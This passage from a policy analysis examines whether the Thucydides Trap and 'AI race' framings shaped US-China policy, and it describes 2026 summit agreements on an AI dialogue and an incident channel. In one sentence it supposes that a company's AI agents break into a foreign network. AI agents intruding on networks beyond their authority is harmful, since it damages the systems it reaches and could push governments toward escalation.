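The most convincing evidence would be government papers, written before the policy changed, in which officials cite the thesis as a reason for a tougher policy. Without such papers, researchers could compare officials who accept the thesis with colleagues who reject it but see the same intelligence. The thesis would also be a plausible cause if policy hardened after a popular book or speech while China's behaviour and strength stayed much the same. Researchers would then have to show that Beijing reacted to American beliefs about war, and not just to American ships and chip rules.

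None of the critics offers evidence like this. Gao asserts that American officials generally expect a war but cites no document or poll. Smith and Zhang argue that Washington is responding to Chinese conduct. That would lead to many of the same policies as adopting the framing, and so would ordinary rivalry, even if leaders had no theory about it.

The Lowy Institute feared that the framing would lead both sides to see every move as part of an unstoppable rivalry, and so rule out the "small, enforceable bargains" that might manage it. But within about four months of Xi's question in Beijing, the two governments had agreed on several. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion, a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, and two giant pandas for Atlanta. The framing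 did not prevent these bargains, but that doesn't show that Allison's warning produced them, since both governments had plenty of economic reasons to deal.

### Does talk of an AI race change anything?

Talk of a race can affect AI policy without any mention of Thucydides. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested its effect in a 2018 survey experiment with American adults. A nationalist message about AI did not measurably change people's views on military investment or on cooperation with China. A message about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for military investment, which is mildly encouraging for Allison. But reading one short text is very different from hearing about a race for years, and the experiment predates ChatGPT.

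The framing's effect on policy is harder to judge. The Trump administration called its 2025 action plan *Winning the AI Race*, and a year later it agreed to AI talks with China. Describing AI as a race evidently does not rule out cooperation, though the talks might have started sooner or gone further without that language. The two countries also continue to compete while they cooperate. The American rule on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Xi was in Shenzhen asking for friendship and no "decoupling".

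People who reject the Trap can still see the rivalry as a race. Gao predicts that China will soon supply its own chips, notes that it generates two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and expects its open-source models to win within two to five years. Xi also prefers to describe competition as a race rather than a wrestling match. That distinction works for ordinary industries, where the runner-up can still do well, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the others.

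### What did the 2026 summits agree on AI?

China's account of the May talks does not mention AI, but the subject rose quickly on the agenda in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

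The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.com, prints both versions of the announcement. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred replacement for "AI", while Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

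The provisions are modest, and neither government promised to limit the training or use of any model. According to CBS News, analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could help in the same way if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. It would do less to ease the fear of falling behind, because a government can report accidents promptly and keep racing the other.

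AI was a minor topic at the Shenzhen summit. In its longer report, Xinhua said Putin called for cooperation on governing AI, but it did not list AI among the main issues the three leaders discussed. *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield* (Wählisch, 2026) describes broad pledges on other matters, including UN reform, energy and nuclear risks.

The next round of the AI dialogue had not yet taken place two days before that summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.
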